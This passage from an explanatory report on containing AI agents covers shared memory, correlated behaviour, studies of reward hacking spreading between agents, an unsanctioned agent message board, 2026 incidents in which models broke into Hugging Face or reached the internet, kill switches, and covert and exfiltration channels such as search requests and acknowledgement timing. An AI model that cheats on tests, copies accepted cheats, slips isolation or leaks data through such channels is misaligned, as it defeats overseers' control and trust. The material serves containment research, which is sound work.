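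Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *No Attacker Needed*, tested this kind of spillover with GPT-4o on two hospital databases and a Slack workspace. One user's harmless habits changed 57 to 71 per cent of later users' results. The researchers had picked habits and tasks that were likely to clash, so these rates show how much one user can affect others through shared memory, and a real office would probably see far fewer errors. Having a language model clean each record before storing it cut the rate from 57 to 6 per cent on Slack, but only from 71 to 33 per cent on one of the hospital databases, where the records included program code.

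Caches, which store recent results so that a computer needn't compute them again, can also connect strangers. In late 2024, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) audited 17 model providers for *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* and found that 7 shared a cache among all their users. At least five providers later made changes.

Agents can use documents as memory when operators switch off the memory they were meant to use. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers gave agents bad goals through their system prompts and disabled the memory feature. Some of the agents passed the goals on through shared files.

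### Messages, common inputs and copies

If two agents in separate sandboxes both save their results in a folder called "final-report", one may have seen the other's folder in a shared store and copied the name. In that case, information has passed between them, whether or not anyone intended it. Alternatively, both may have read a template that uses the name, or they may be copies of a model that tends to choose it.

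Two sandboxed agents might choose the same folder name because one sent the other a message, because both read the same template, or because they are copies of the same model. Only a message breaks isolation, and operators can test for it. If they change what one agent writes and the other's behaviour stays the same, the agents are probably not exchanging messages. If editing the template in one sandbox changes the folder name there, the shared template explains the match. If the match persists after both changes but disappears when a different model replaces one of the agents, the agents matched because they were copies.

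Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a project in which 30 agents running on one model started at the same time, and 18 of them gave their branch of the code the same name, "mvp-game-loop". The agents had a shared forum, but Anthropic attributes the match to their shared model and nearly identical context. In another experiment, agents competing to sell identical goods matched each other's prices to the penny by reading a public list of offers, even after every direct channel was removed. In this case messages did pass between the agents, because each agent's price was data that the others could read.

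Instances that act alike can be dangerous even if they never exchange messages. If each of 100 independent instances has a 1 per cent chance of misbehaving, on average one will. If all 100 always make the same choice, there is a 1 per cent chance that they all misbehave together, and otherwise none do. The average is the same, but a monitoring team that can deal with one rogue agent may not be able to deal with a hundred.

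In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, an essay for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Anderson argues that laboratories underestimate correlated failures, in which bad behaviour could spread from agent to agent or some feature of a shared environment could set off many agents at once. Neither requires a model that has been secretly waiting for its chance, so evidence that models lack stable hidden goals doesn't rule out these failures. Anderson admits that it is not yet clear how strongly bad behaviour spreads between agents.

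### Focal points

In 1960 the economist Thomas Schelling described how people coordinate without communicating. Suppose two people each name a number from 1 to 100 and win a prize if the numbers match. Random guesses would match 1 per cent of the time, but people often choose 1, 50 or 100. Schelling called such options focal points. They stand out for reasons that have nothing to do with the prize, and each player can expect the other to notice them.

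If one instance gives answer r with probability pᵣ and another gives it with probability qᵣ, the chance that they agree is

A = Σᵣ pᵣ qᵣ

Copies of a model given the same input have the same probability of giving each answer. If the model gives one answer 80 per cent of the time, two copies will therefore agree at least 64 per cent of the time, even if neither considers what the other might do. Focal points increase agreement further when each copy chooses an answer because it expects the other to choose it too.

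In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) separated the two effects. They asked 16 language models and 301 people in the United States open questions such as "name a city". Some only had to give a valid answer, some had to match an unseen partner's answer, and some had to give a different answer from their partner's. The table shows how often two players gave the same answer.

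| Instruction | Two people | Two different models | Two copies of one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give any valid answer | 14% | 37% | 58% |
| Match your partner | 31% | 53% | 72% |
| Differ from your partner | 4% | 9% | 27% |

Copies agreed 58 per cent of the time when they had no reason to match, and only 14 percentage points more often when they tried to. Most of their agreement therefore came from being alike. But the models also used focal points when trying to match. The number 1 made up 78.8 per cent of their answers in that case, compared with 5.8 per cent when any number would do.

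The models were much worse than people at giving different answers from their partners. They had plenty of answers available, since copies agreed only 12 per cent of the time when the researchers had each one list up to 100 options and pick one at random. Telling a model that its partner was an identical copy made little difference on average.

*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 20 models with earlier groups of people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. The main models did about as well as the Amsterdam group but clearly worse than the Nottingham group on questions where the obvious answer depended on culture. More reasoning didn't help. One model often wrote a long justification and then chose whichever option came first in a randomly ordered list.

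Coordination is harder in larger groups. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had copies of 13 models play single-round games without communicating. They compared the results with a Nash equilibrium, an outcome where no player can do better by changing only their own choice. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash reached the best possible joint result in five of seven kinds of two-player game. In games between teams, with four to six agents and three options each, nearly all the models tested did worse than the equilibrium. The researchers left their two strongest models out of the team games because of the cost, so these results may understate what groups of leading models can do.

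Language models, especially copies of the same model, converge on simple choices without communicating. Coordinating on a plan is harder because they must agree at every step. If two copies had an independent 72 per cent chance of matching on each of ten choices, they would match on all ten less than 4 per cent of the time. Real choices are not independent, so the true figure could be well above that. However, a single shared file that sets out the plan would remove the need to guess.

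### How cheating spreads

The most detailed evidence of such a file's effects concerns reward hacking, in which an agent gets a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how its work is graded. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six frontier models and 20,111 agents, with designs and predictions fixed in advance.

Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which correct code always failed. The instructions forbade writing code to suit particular tests and told the agent to stop and explain if it couldn't complete the task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway. Every agent worked in a private copy of the task, but agents in teams could also open a record of their teammates' code. This record usually showed whether an automatic check had accepted the code.

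Seven per cent of agents cheated when working alone. In teams, the rate was 94 per cent among agents that had seen a teammate's cheating accepted and 4 per cent among those that had seen only honest work.

Exposure doesn't explain the whole difference between 7 and 94 per cent. A third of the team agents cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team instructions saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When single agents received that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. A later experiment measured the effect of exposure more cleanly, because it varied only the number of accepted cheats in the record.

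| Model | No accepted cheats | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. In all 84 runs where it could see an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test instead. It is still unclear which company's models resist cheating best. In another 2026 study that Vaid cites, Claude Opus 4.7 copied its teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

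Many agents still cheated after seeing a cheat that had been caught. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed a cheat's acceptance cut copying from 96 to 68 per cent. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them cheated too. Agents seem to treat acceptance as permission, but even a rejected cheat shows them code that passes the test.

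The timing of warnings mattered. When an honest agent posted a warning in the team's chat, 20 per cent of agents cheated if the record didn't show whether the cheat had passed, compared with 82 per cent if it showed that the cheat had passed.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the unlabelled code of six neighbours and one planted agent always cheated. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. Most of the cheating neighbours were agents that began cheating during the run, rather than planted ones, so the gap may partly reflect circumstances that neighbours shared. Cheating also depended heavily on the task, as none of 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem.

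The habit of cheating carried over to new problems, but mostly within one conversation. When agents moved on to a new problem with an empty record in the same conversation, 70 per cent of those that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat, compared with 32 per cent of those whose first record had also been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only its predecessor's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 per cent. Clearing the context window between jobs therefore seems worthwhile, even if some notes remain.

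For sandboxed systems, the study shows that private workspaces offer little protection when all agents can read a shared record. Vaid supplied that record, so the study can't show whether agents would look for one or create one themselves. It also doesn't show that escape attempts would spread as cheating did. Every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and about four fifths of the agents ran on one model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

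### The message board at OpenAI

In August 2026 the evaluation group METR reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by one of the three investigators.

The investigators had limited access. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) say in the full report that they worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in total. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' raw reasoning, nearly all from the week of 7 to 13 July. Their agreement with OpenAI covered only how the agents behaved, reasoned and collaborated in connection with a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked and how far the security breach went. METR thinks a full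 investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

The report is more credible because the investigators took no payment from OpenAI and state that, apart from the redactions they note, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. Six days and 1,300 transcripts are enough to establish that the agents communicated, but not how often isolation fails at OpenAI or elsewhere. Such message boards also existed before the week studied. Greenblatt notes that OpenAI itself has dated them back to May.

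### Isolation, training or both

Where instances are supposed to work alone, the obvious response is stricter isolation, because it doesn't depend on their goals. Each instance can have a private place to write and a read-only copy of any data they all need. *DreamBench-SWE* (2026), a test of agents' memory, gives every run a separate memory because leaks between runs would spoil its comparisons. Pirch and colleagues found no deliberate isolation policy in the personal agents they studied, and suggest that an agent with several users would need a separate session cache and workspace for each user. These measures don't close the slower paths through shared hardware.

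Isolation may also reduce agents' performance less than people expect. Anthropic had 45 agents with a shared forum look for security flaws in 15 software projects, and compared them with agents that each searched an assigned area alone. The group found 266 flaws and the separate agents found 21, though the group used about four times as much text. About half of the flaws the group found were outside the areas assigned to the separate agents. Inside those areas, the two methods found about as many flaws for the same amount of text. Agents that build one program together cannot be isolated this way, because they have to read each other's code.

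For those teams, operators can control what enters the shared record. *AgentKernel* (2026), a design for an agent operating system, keeps each agent's memory private unless someone explicitly authorises sharing. Vaid suggests accepting code only after it passes hidden tests, and sending warnings to the team before acceptance. Deleting rejected cheats from the record also seems sensible, although Vaid has not tested it.

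Isolating copies of a model from each other does not stop them from acting alike. Layered checks work best when their misses are unrelated, but a second reviewer that is a copy of the first would tend to miss the same bad actions. Anderson therefore recommends monitors from a different model family. That should help, but Ballestero and colleagues' results suggest that different models still respond alike more often than people do.

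Training affects how agents treat each other. Opus 5.5's record in Vaid's experiments suggests that a model can learn to ignore a bad example, and OpenAI believes that training agents to work under an orchestrating agent was an important reason they deferred to others. But changing the training can create new problems. Anderson recalls that when Anthropic trained Claude to resist hostile agents, the model began to lie and form illegal cartels in a simulated business contest. Anthropic concludes that aligning each agent individually doesn't guarantee good coordination.

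Containment requires both cutting unnecessary links between instances and training models not to misuse the links that remain. If instances have no reason to share data, operators should cut the link rather than rely on training to make it harmless, particularly if they don't trust the model. When instances are meant to share data, developers have to rely more on training, and they should test models in groups where each model can see other agents' graded work. A model that almost never cheats alone could pass every individual test and still copy the first cheat it sees a grader accept.

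## Supplying data to a sandbox without opening a way out

Instances that are separated from one another still need to get data from somewhere. An agent that repairs software, for example, needs documentation and library code. Operators often give it "read-only" access, which lets it fetch material but not upload or edit any. Despite the name, this access usually lets information out as well as in.

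### Why read-only access is seldom one-way

To fetch a web page, an agent sends a request to the computer that hosts it. Whoever runs the site can see which page was requested, when, and often some search terms. If an agent looks up a client's name together with the word "bankruptcy", the search company learns something confidential about the client, even though the agent was only reading.

The Bell-LaPadula rules let a secret program read a public file. On a single computer this is safe because, as *A Pump for Rapid, Reliable, Secure Communication* (Kang and Moskowitz, 1993) points out, the operating system handles the read and the public side gets no sign that it happened. On the web, the public side handles the read itself, so the same permission lets information out.

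Requests are what Lampson called legitimate channels, since the agent can't do its job without them, and they can carry a lot. An agent that picks one of 1,000 documents sends log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, to whoever provides them. A search box that accepts 30 letters and spaces can carry up to

30 × log₂ 27 ≈ 143 bits

in one search. A covert channel at 0.1 bits per second would need about 24 minutes to carry as much, so there is little point in closing slow timing channels while an agent can type freely into somebody else's search box.

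Reading a web page can also change things. Under web standards, an ordinary page request shouldn't alter anything, but a site may not comply. For example, opening a link in an email may confirm a subscription or cancel an appointment.

The main danger with a well-meaning agent is that it reveals private data by accident or because of a prompt injection. An untrustworthy model could use requests to reach people and systems outside. In both cases, who answers the requests matters a great deal, and it is the main difference between the ways of supplying data. The table lists these ways, starting with the least strict.

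| Way of supplying data | Who receives the agent's requests | How current the data is |
|---|---|---|
| Live access with filters | Any site that the filter doesn't block | Current |
| Approved list of sites | The sites on the list | Current |
| Local copies of software and documents | The operator's own server | As of the last update |
| Offline replica of the web | The operator's own server | As of the last collection of pages |
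| One-way link | Nobody outside | As of the last delivery |

### Live access, approved sites and local copies

With filtered live access, a program between the sandbox and the internet inspects traffic in both directions. It can block uploads, known malicious sites and requests that contain something resembling a password, and check incoming pages for planted instructions. The agent gets current information from the real web, but operators have to anticipate everything they want to block. A filter may recognise a password, but it can't detect what an ordinary-looking search conveys to the person who receives it.

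An approved list blocks every site that isn't on it, including those nobody has thought about. This suits narrow jobs. An agent that fills in tax returns may need only a few government sites, but one that researches washing machines would need hundreds, and its list would grow every week.

Operators should judge a site by what it lets visitors do, as well as by its reputation. A well-known code-sharing site may be honest and competently run, but anyone can publish there, so its pages are untrusted input. An agent with an account could publish there too. Approving a site means letting it receive requests, which is a separate decision from trusting its content.

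Local copies keep the sandbox's requests from going to outside servers. Before the job starts, operators download the libraries, manuals and data it will need and put them on a server that the sandbox can reach. They can check each download against the publisher's digital signature, which confirms who issued it but not that it is safe.

Some servers that hold local copies fetch a missing item from the internet when a user asks for it, which turns the agent's request into an outgoing one again. It is better to update the copies on a schedule that the agent can't influence. The agent will then sometimes lack a library it needs and have to manage without it or ask an engineer. If the engineer adds whatever the agent asks for, the agent has a slow form of live access.

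### Offline replicas

Local copies work when operators know what a job will require. When they don't, as in open-ended research, the intended alternative is an offline replica, which is a stored or simulated copy of web content or services. OpenAI calls its version an "offline world". According to 林 (2026), *OpenAI以離線網頁訓練前沿模型，限制代理連外*, models practise searching, browsing and operating web applications using pages that OpenAI has already indexed and cached.

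To an agent, a replica works much like the web. The agent sends a search, a local index returns matching pages, and the agent opens one from storage. The replica differs from the web when the agent follows a link to a page that nobody stored. OpenAI's *Offline web search in ChatGPT*, a help page about a similar feature for business customers, warns that deeper navigation may reach only pages already in the index or cache.

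Small gaps add up over a long task. If the replica contains a share c of the pages that agents want, and a task needs k of them, the chance of having them all is

cᵏ

when the gaps are independent. With 95 per cent coverage, a task that needs ten pages has all of them about 60 per cent of the time, and with 99 per cent coverage, about 90 per cent. Real gaps cluster, so some tasks will work perfectly and others will be hopeless. Developers can restrict training to tasks whose pages are all present, but the agent may then get used to a web where the answer always exists.

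Stored pages also can't respond to new input. If the agent fills in a booking form, the reply has to come from a simulated booking service built beforehand, or a language model has to generate it, as in OpenAI's Codex replays.

A replica makes incoming data easier to control. It will still contain any instructions planted before the pages were collected, but no attacker can watch how the agent responds and then improve the wording. Operators can search the whole collection once for planted instructions and leave out the manuals for their own sandbox. Two models can also read exactly the same pages, which makes comparisons fairer and meets the requirement of Babcock and colleagues that tests be reproducible.

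### One-way links

Everything so far depends on correctly configured software. A one-way link is built so that data can pass in only one direction. In the usual optical design, a fibre joins two machines. The sending machine has a light source, and the receiving machine has only a light detector. No software error on the receiving side can send anything back along that fibre, because the receiving machine has no light source.

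This breaks the ordinary way of moving data. In the usual procedure, as Kang and Moskowitz describe it, the sender transmits a message and waits for an acknowledgement, a short reply confirming that the message arrived. The sender deletes its copy once the acknowledgement comes, but transmits the message again if it receives an error or gets no reply in time. Acknowledgements also stop a fast sender from overwhelming a slow receiver. Most internet connections can't begin until the other side has replied.

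Over a one-way link, the sender has to transmit without knowing whether anything arrived. The receiver can notice that a piece is missing, but it can't report the gap. The simplest remedy is repetition. If the link loses each packet (a small piece of a file) with probability q, and the sender transmits r copies of each, the chance that all m packets arrive is

(1 − qʳ)ᵐ

A file of a million packets, about 1.5 gigabytes, loses about 1,000 of them when sent once over a link that drops one packet in a thousand. With two copies, the whole file arrives about 37 per cent of the time, and with three, 99.9 per cent. These figures assume independent losses. In practice a receiver that falls behind can lose a long run of packets, so engineers send slowly and spread the copies out. They also use error-correcting codes, which add less data than full copies do.

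The agent can't ask for anything over a one-way link, so operators have to guess what it will need. These links are therefore most useful for updating a local copy or replica, for example every night. They don't filter the contents of a delivery, so a web page with a planted instruction crosses as easily as any other page.

The job's results also have to leave the sandbox. The one-way link only prevents the supply path from being an exit too. The remaining exit can then be quite narrow. For example, a person could read each proposed software change before it leaves.

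### How the Pump limits acknowledgements

Some systems can't tolerate lost data, and repeating everything three times is wasteful. The Naval Research Laboratory's Data Pump, designed by Kang and Moskowitz, keeps the acknowledgements but limits what their timing can reveal. It passes data from a less secret system to a more secret one, which for a sandbox means from the outside supplier to the inside.

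In a conventional transfer, the inside sends its acknowledgements straight to the supplier. The Pump is a trusted device that stands between the two:

1. The supplier sends a message to the Pump.
2. The Pump puts the message in a buffer, a waiting area with room for n messages, and sends the supplier an acknowledgement.
3. The Pump passes the message to the inside, waits for the inside's acknowledgement, and then deletes the message.

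The Pump doesn't pass the inside's own acknowledgements on to the supplier. But when its buffer is full, it can't accept another message until the inside takes one, so the supplier's wait again depends on what the inside does.

The Pump therefore adjusts its random delays so that, on average, the supplier waits about as long as the inside has recently been taking to accept a message:

L̄ ≈ H̄ₘ

Here L̄ is the supplier's average wait, and H̄ₘ is the average of the inside's last m response times. The supplier sends at about the speed at which the inside reads, so the buffer rarely fills. One unusually slow response has little effect, because it is only one of m values in the average and random noise obscures the change. If nobody is trying to leak anything, the delays do little harm, since the supplier gains little by sending faster than the inside can read.

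Let O be the shortest time in which the supplier can send a message and get an acknowledgement. Kang and Moskowitz put the worst-case capacity of the conventional arrangement at 1/O bits per unit of time. With the Pump, the limit is

C < 1/(n × O)

provided that m is at least as large as n. If O is 10 milliseconds, the conventional arrangement could leak up to 100 bits per second, the level above which the Orange Book calls a channel "high". A buffer for 100 messages brings the limit down to 1 bit per second, and a buffer for 1,000 messages to 0.1.

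The limit is not fully proved. Kang and Moskowitz judged that it also holds for signals sent through the moving average alone, but thought a complete analysis of that case would be complicated. Like any capacity limit, it also gives little protection to a one-bit secret.

Kang, Moskowitz and Lee (1996), in *A network pump*, extended the pump to networks, where a designer also has to share the capacity fairly and resist attempts to overload the system. According to Kang, Moskowitz and Chincheck, in *The Pump*, the laboratory finished a hardware version in January 2004, and the US Navy accredited it. *Characterizing the Efficacy of the NRL Network Pump* describes the pump as a standard for reducing covert channels in systems with several levels of secrecy.

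Sandbox operators can often use something simpler than the Pump. Kang and Moskowitz note that this timing channel can't exist if the buffer never fills. An operator who delivers 20 gigabytes to a machine with 100 gigabytes of free disk space can acknowledge each piece as soon as it is on the disk. If the delivery finishes before the model starts running, the model can't influence the acknowledgements. The Pump is worth its complexity when data has to keep arriving during the job.

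### The incidents of 2026

Until 2026, AI laboratories commonly let models use the live web during training and testing. Three disclosures that year made this practice harder to defend. In July, OpenAI models taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face's production systems (Campus Technology, *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach*, 2026). On 20 September, an OpenAI research model gained limited internet access during a training run. In October, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on live websites, including submitting real forms, during tests and internal use (Southern, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, 2026).

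In its first response, OpenAI kept some live access but restricted it more tightly. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) describes how the company stopped running frontier models in its research clusters on any job that could execute code or use tools able to reach the internet. The company then reviewed each job before letting it resume. It also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release.

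The new rules required stronger sandboxes and a network in which compromising one component would not be enough to reach the internet. OpenAI also removed shared services that might be vulnerable. The September incident shows how hard it is to block every route to a live network when a single missed route is enough to reach it. It doesn't prove that the rules would have failed once fully applied, because OpenAI had only begun to apply them in August.

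After the September incident, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. It then moved all frontier training to the offline replica. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI cuts live internet from all frontier model training* that OpenAI intends to keep frontier training there until better safeguards exist.

The agents are offline, but OpenAI still needs outside connections to the infrastructure around them to run and monitor its experiments, so it has to restrict traffic on those connections and movement between its internal systems. OpenAI can't yet physically isolate the whole research network.

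Anthropic cut live internet access for all its internal evaluations on 9 October. Its announcement concerned evaluations, while OpenAI's replica covers frontier reinforcement learning and most evaluations. Neither measure takes released products off the live web, where customers expect their agents to work.

### Stopping a job

A replica makes it less likely that a model reaches the internet, but operators also need to be able to stop one that does. In September they were slow to do so, and the training job ran for about two and a half hours after staff began looking into an alert, as 林 reports. According to the headline of TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*, the kill switch also failed.

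OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the replacement, a central system that tracks every research job using a model and can halt the model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Each time a job requests more output, the software running the model checks whether the job still has permission. It refuses if someone has stopped the job. It also refuses if Control Room has broken down or somebody has switched it off or tampered with it, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026). The halt can take up to 35 seconds because the system stores permissions for a short time, and OpenAI is trying to make it immediate.

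The two-and-a-half-hour figure starts when people began to investigate and includes the time they took to decide, while the thirty-five-second figure starts once they have decided. Control Room removes the delay in carrying out an order, but a hesitant team could still take an hour to decide.

Refusing by default is a good design for an untrustworthy model, because breaking the safeguard also stops the model. It also means that a fault in Control Room can halt all of OpenAI's frontier research, a drawback the company has evidently accepted.

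### Testing the containment

OpenAI has its strongest models test the containment continually. For the tests it reported in October, it used an isolated copy of its research infrastructure and gave the models source code, configuration files and information about possible weaknesses. In some tests, OpenAI assumed that an agent had already taken control of the machine it was running on and checked whether the surrounding network would still contain it.

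The models found software flaws and configuration errors. Engineers reproduced the problems and confirmed the repairs, and OpenAI sent fixes to several open-source projects, including the Linux kernel. Constantin reports that OpenAI found no easy way out that its monitors would miss, but expects future models to find flaws it doesn't yet know about.

This is better evidence than a test by attackers who know nothing about the system, because the models started with a lot of help. But the testers belong to the same family as the models that OpenAI wants to contain. If those models were untrustworthy, they would have a reason to leave some flaws unreported, and the test results would look the same whether no model found a flaw or one found it and didn't report it. Using staff and outside specialists, or models from another developer, would make the tests more independent. METR published an outside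 review in October, but it covered OpenAI's monitoring only up to 21 July, and METR has not assessed the later improvements.

### Stale data

Working offline is expensive. *OpenAI odstřihla trénink AI od internetu* (Kurfürst, 2026) relays TechCrunch's report that people at AI laboratories had recently described developing AI without internet access as almost unworkable. That was too strong, since OpenAI resumed frontier training within eleven days. OpenAI had already said in August that its stricter security brought great cost and delays to research, though it gave no figures. It also estimates that monitoring its models' behaviour takes roughly 20 per cent as much computing as running them.

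The most obvious cost of a replica is that its contents go out of date. Suppose a page changes at random moments, once every D days on average, and operators collect a new copy every T days. The average share of the time for which the copy is still correct is

(D/T) × (1 − e^(−T/D))

| The page changes, on average | Correct with weekly copying | Correct with copying every 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Every day | 14% | 3% |
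| Every 30 days | 89% | 63% |
| Every year | 99% | 96% |

Manuals and encyclopaedia articles change slowly enough to be copied monthly, but news and prices go out of date sooner. It makes sense to copy different kinds of pages at different intervals, although the replica will then contain pages from different dates that may contradict each other. An agent could find a June announcement of a new product and a shop page from May that doesn't list it.

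Stale data matters less for training than it seems, because the developer wants the model to learn how to search and how to judge what it finds, and last month's news is nearly as good for that as today's. Staleness is a more serious problem for evaluations of how well an agent follows current events, and for agents doing real work. For example, an agent updating a company's price list today can't use a supplier's page from last month.

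### Less realistic training

A model that learns in a replica practises on sites where its actions have no consequences. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that, in the incidents the company reported in July, a misconfigured evaluation environment gave models access to the real internet. The models' instructions described the environment as a simulation without internet access, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. Anthropic later found that Claude tended to disregard or misinterpret evidence that it was using the real internet.

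Training in replicas could strengthen that habit, just as realistic tests could. This gives developers a reason to train models to follow the same rules on a copied site as on a real one. If submitting a form without permission would be wrong on a live booking site, the model should lose its reward for doing so in the replica. Developers also have a reason not to tell models that nothing around them is real, since a single configuration error can make that false.

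Replicas can also hide the behaviour that developers most need to find. Anthropic learned about the submitted forms because the sites were live. If a replica had only served stored pages, the model would have had no working form to submit, and the test would have shown no problem. Simulating working forms takes a lot of effort, but it seems worth doing for the actions that would cause the most harm.

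### Services that have to be trusted

A sandbox that uses a replica instead of live access depends on the local server, the search index and whatever software updates them, rather than on a filter. Thousands of sandboxes may share these services, so a flaw in one service can affect every sandbox at once. A shared service that stores what agents write can also connect the sandboxes, as the message board at OpenAI did.

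OpenAI's August rules partly address this by requiring stronger isolation for code that models write and for any software that a model's output could compromise. A search service is in the second group because it processes text that the model wrote. A plain folder of files is safer because the software that serves it does much less.

Giving each sandbox its own copy of the data avoids sharing, but whether this is practical depends on the data's size. A 2-gigabyte folder of manuals copied to 1,000 sandboxes takes 2 terabytes, which fits on one ordinary disk, while a 10-terabyte replica of the web would take 10,000 terabytes. Operators can therefore copy the manuals and code libraries for every sandbox and share only the large replica, on a server that accepts no changes from the agents and keeps no record that they can read.
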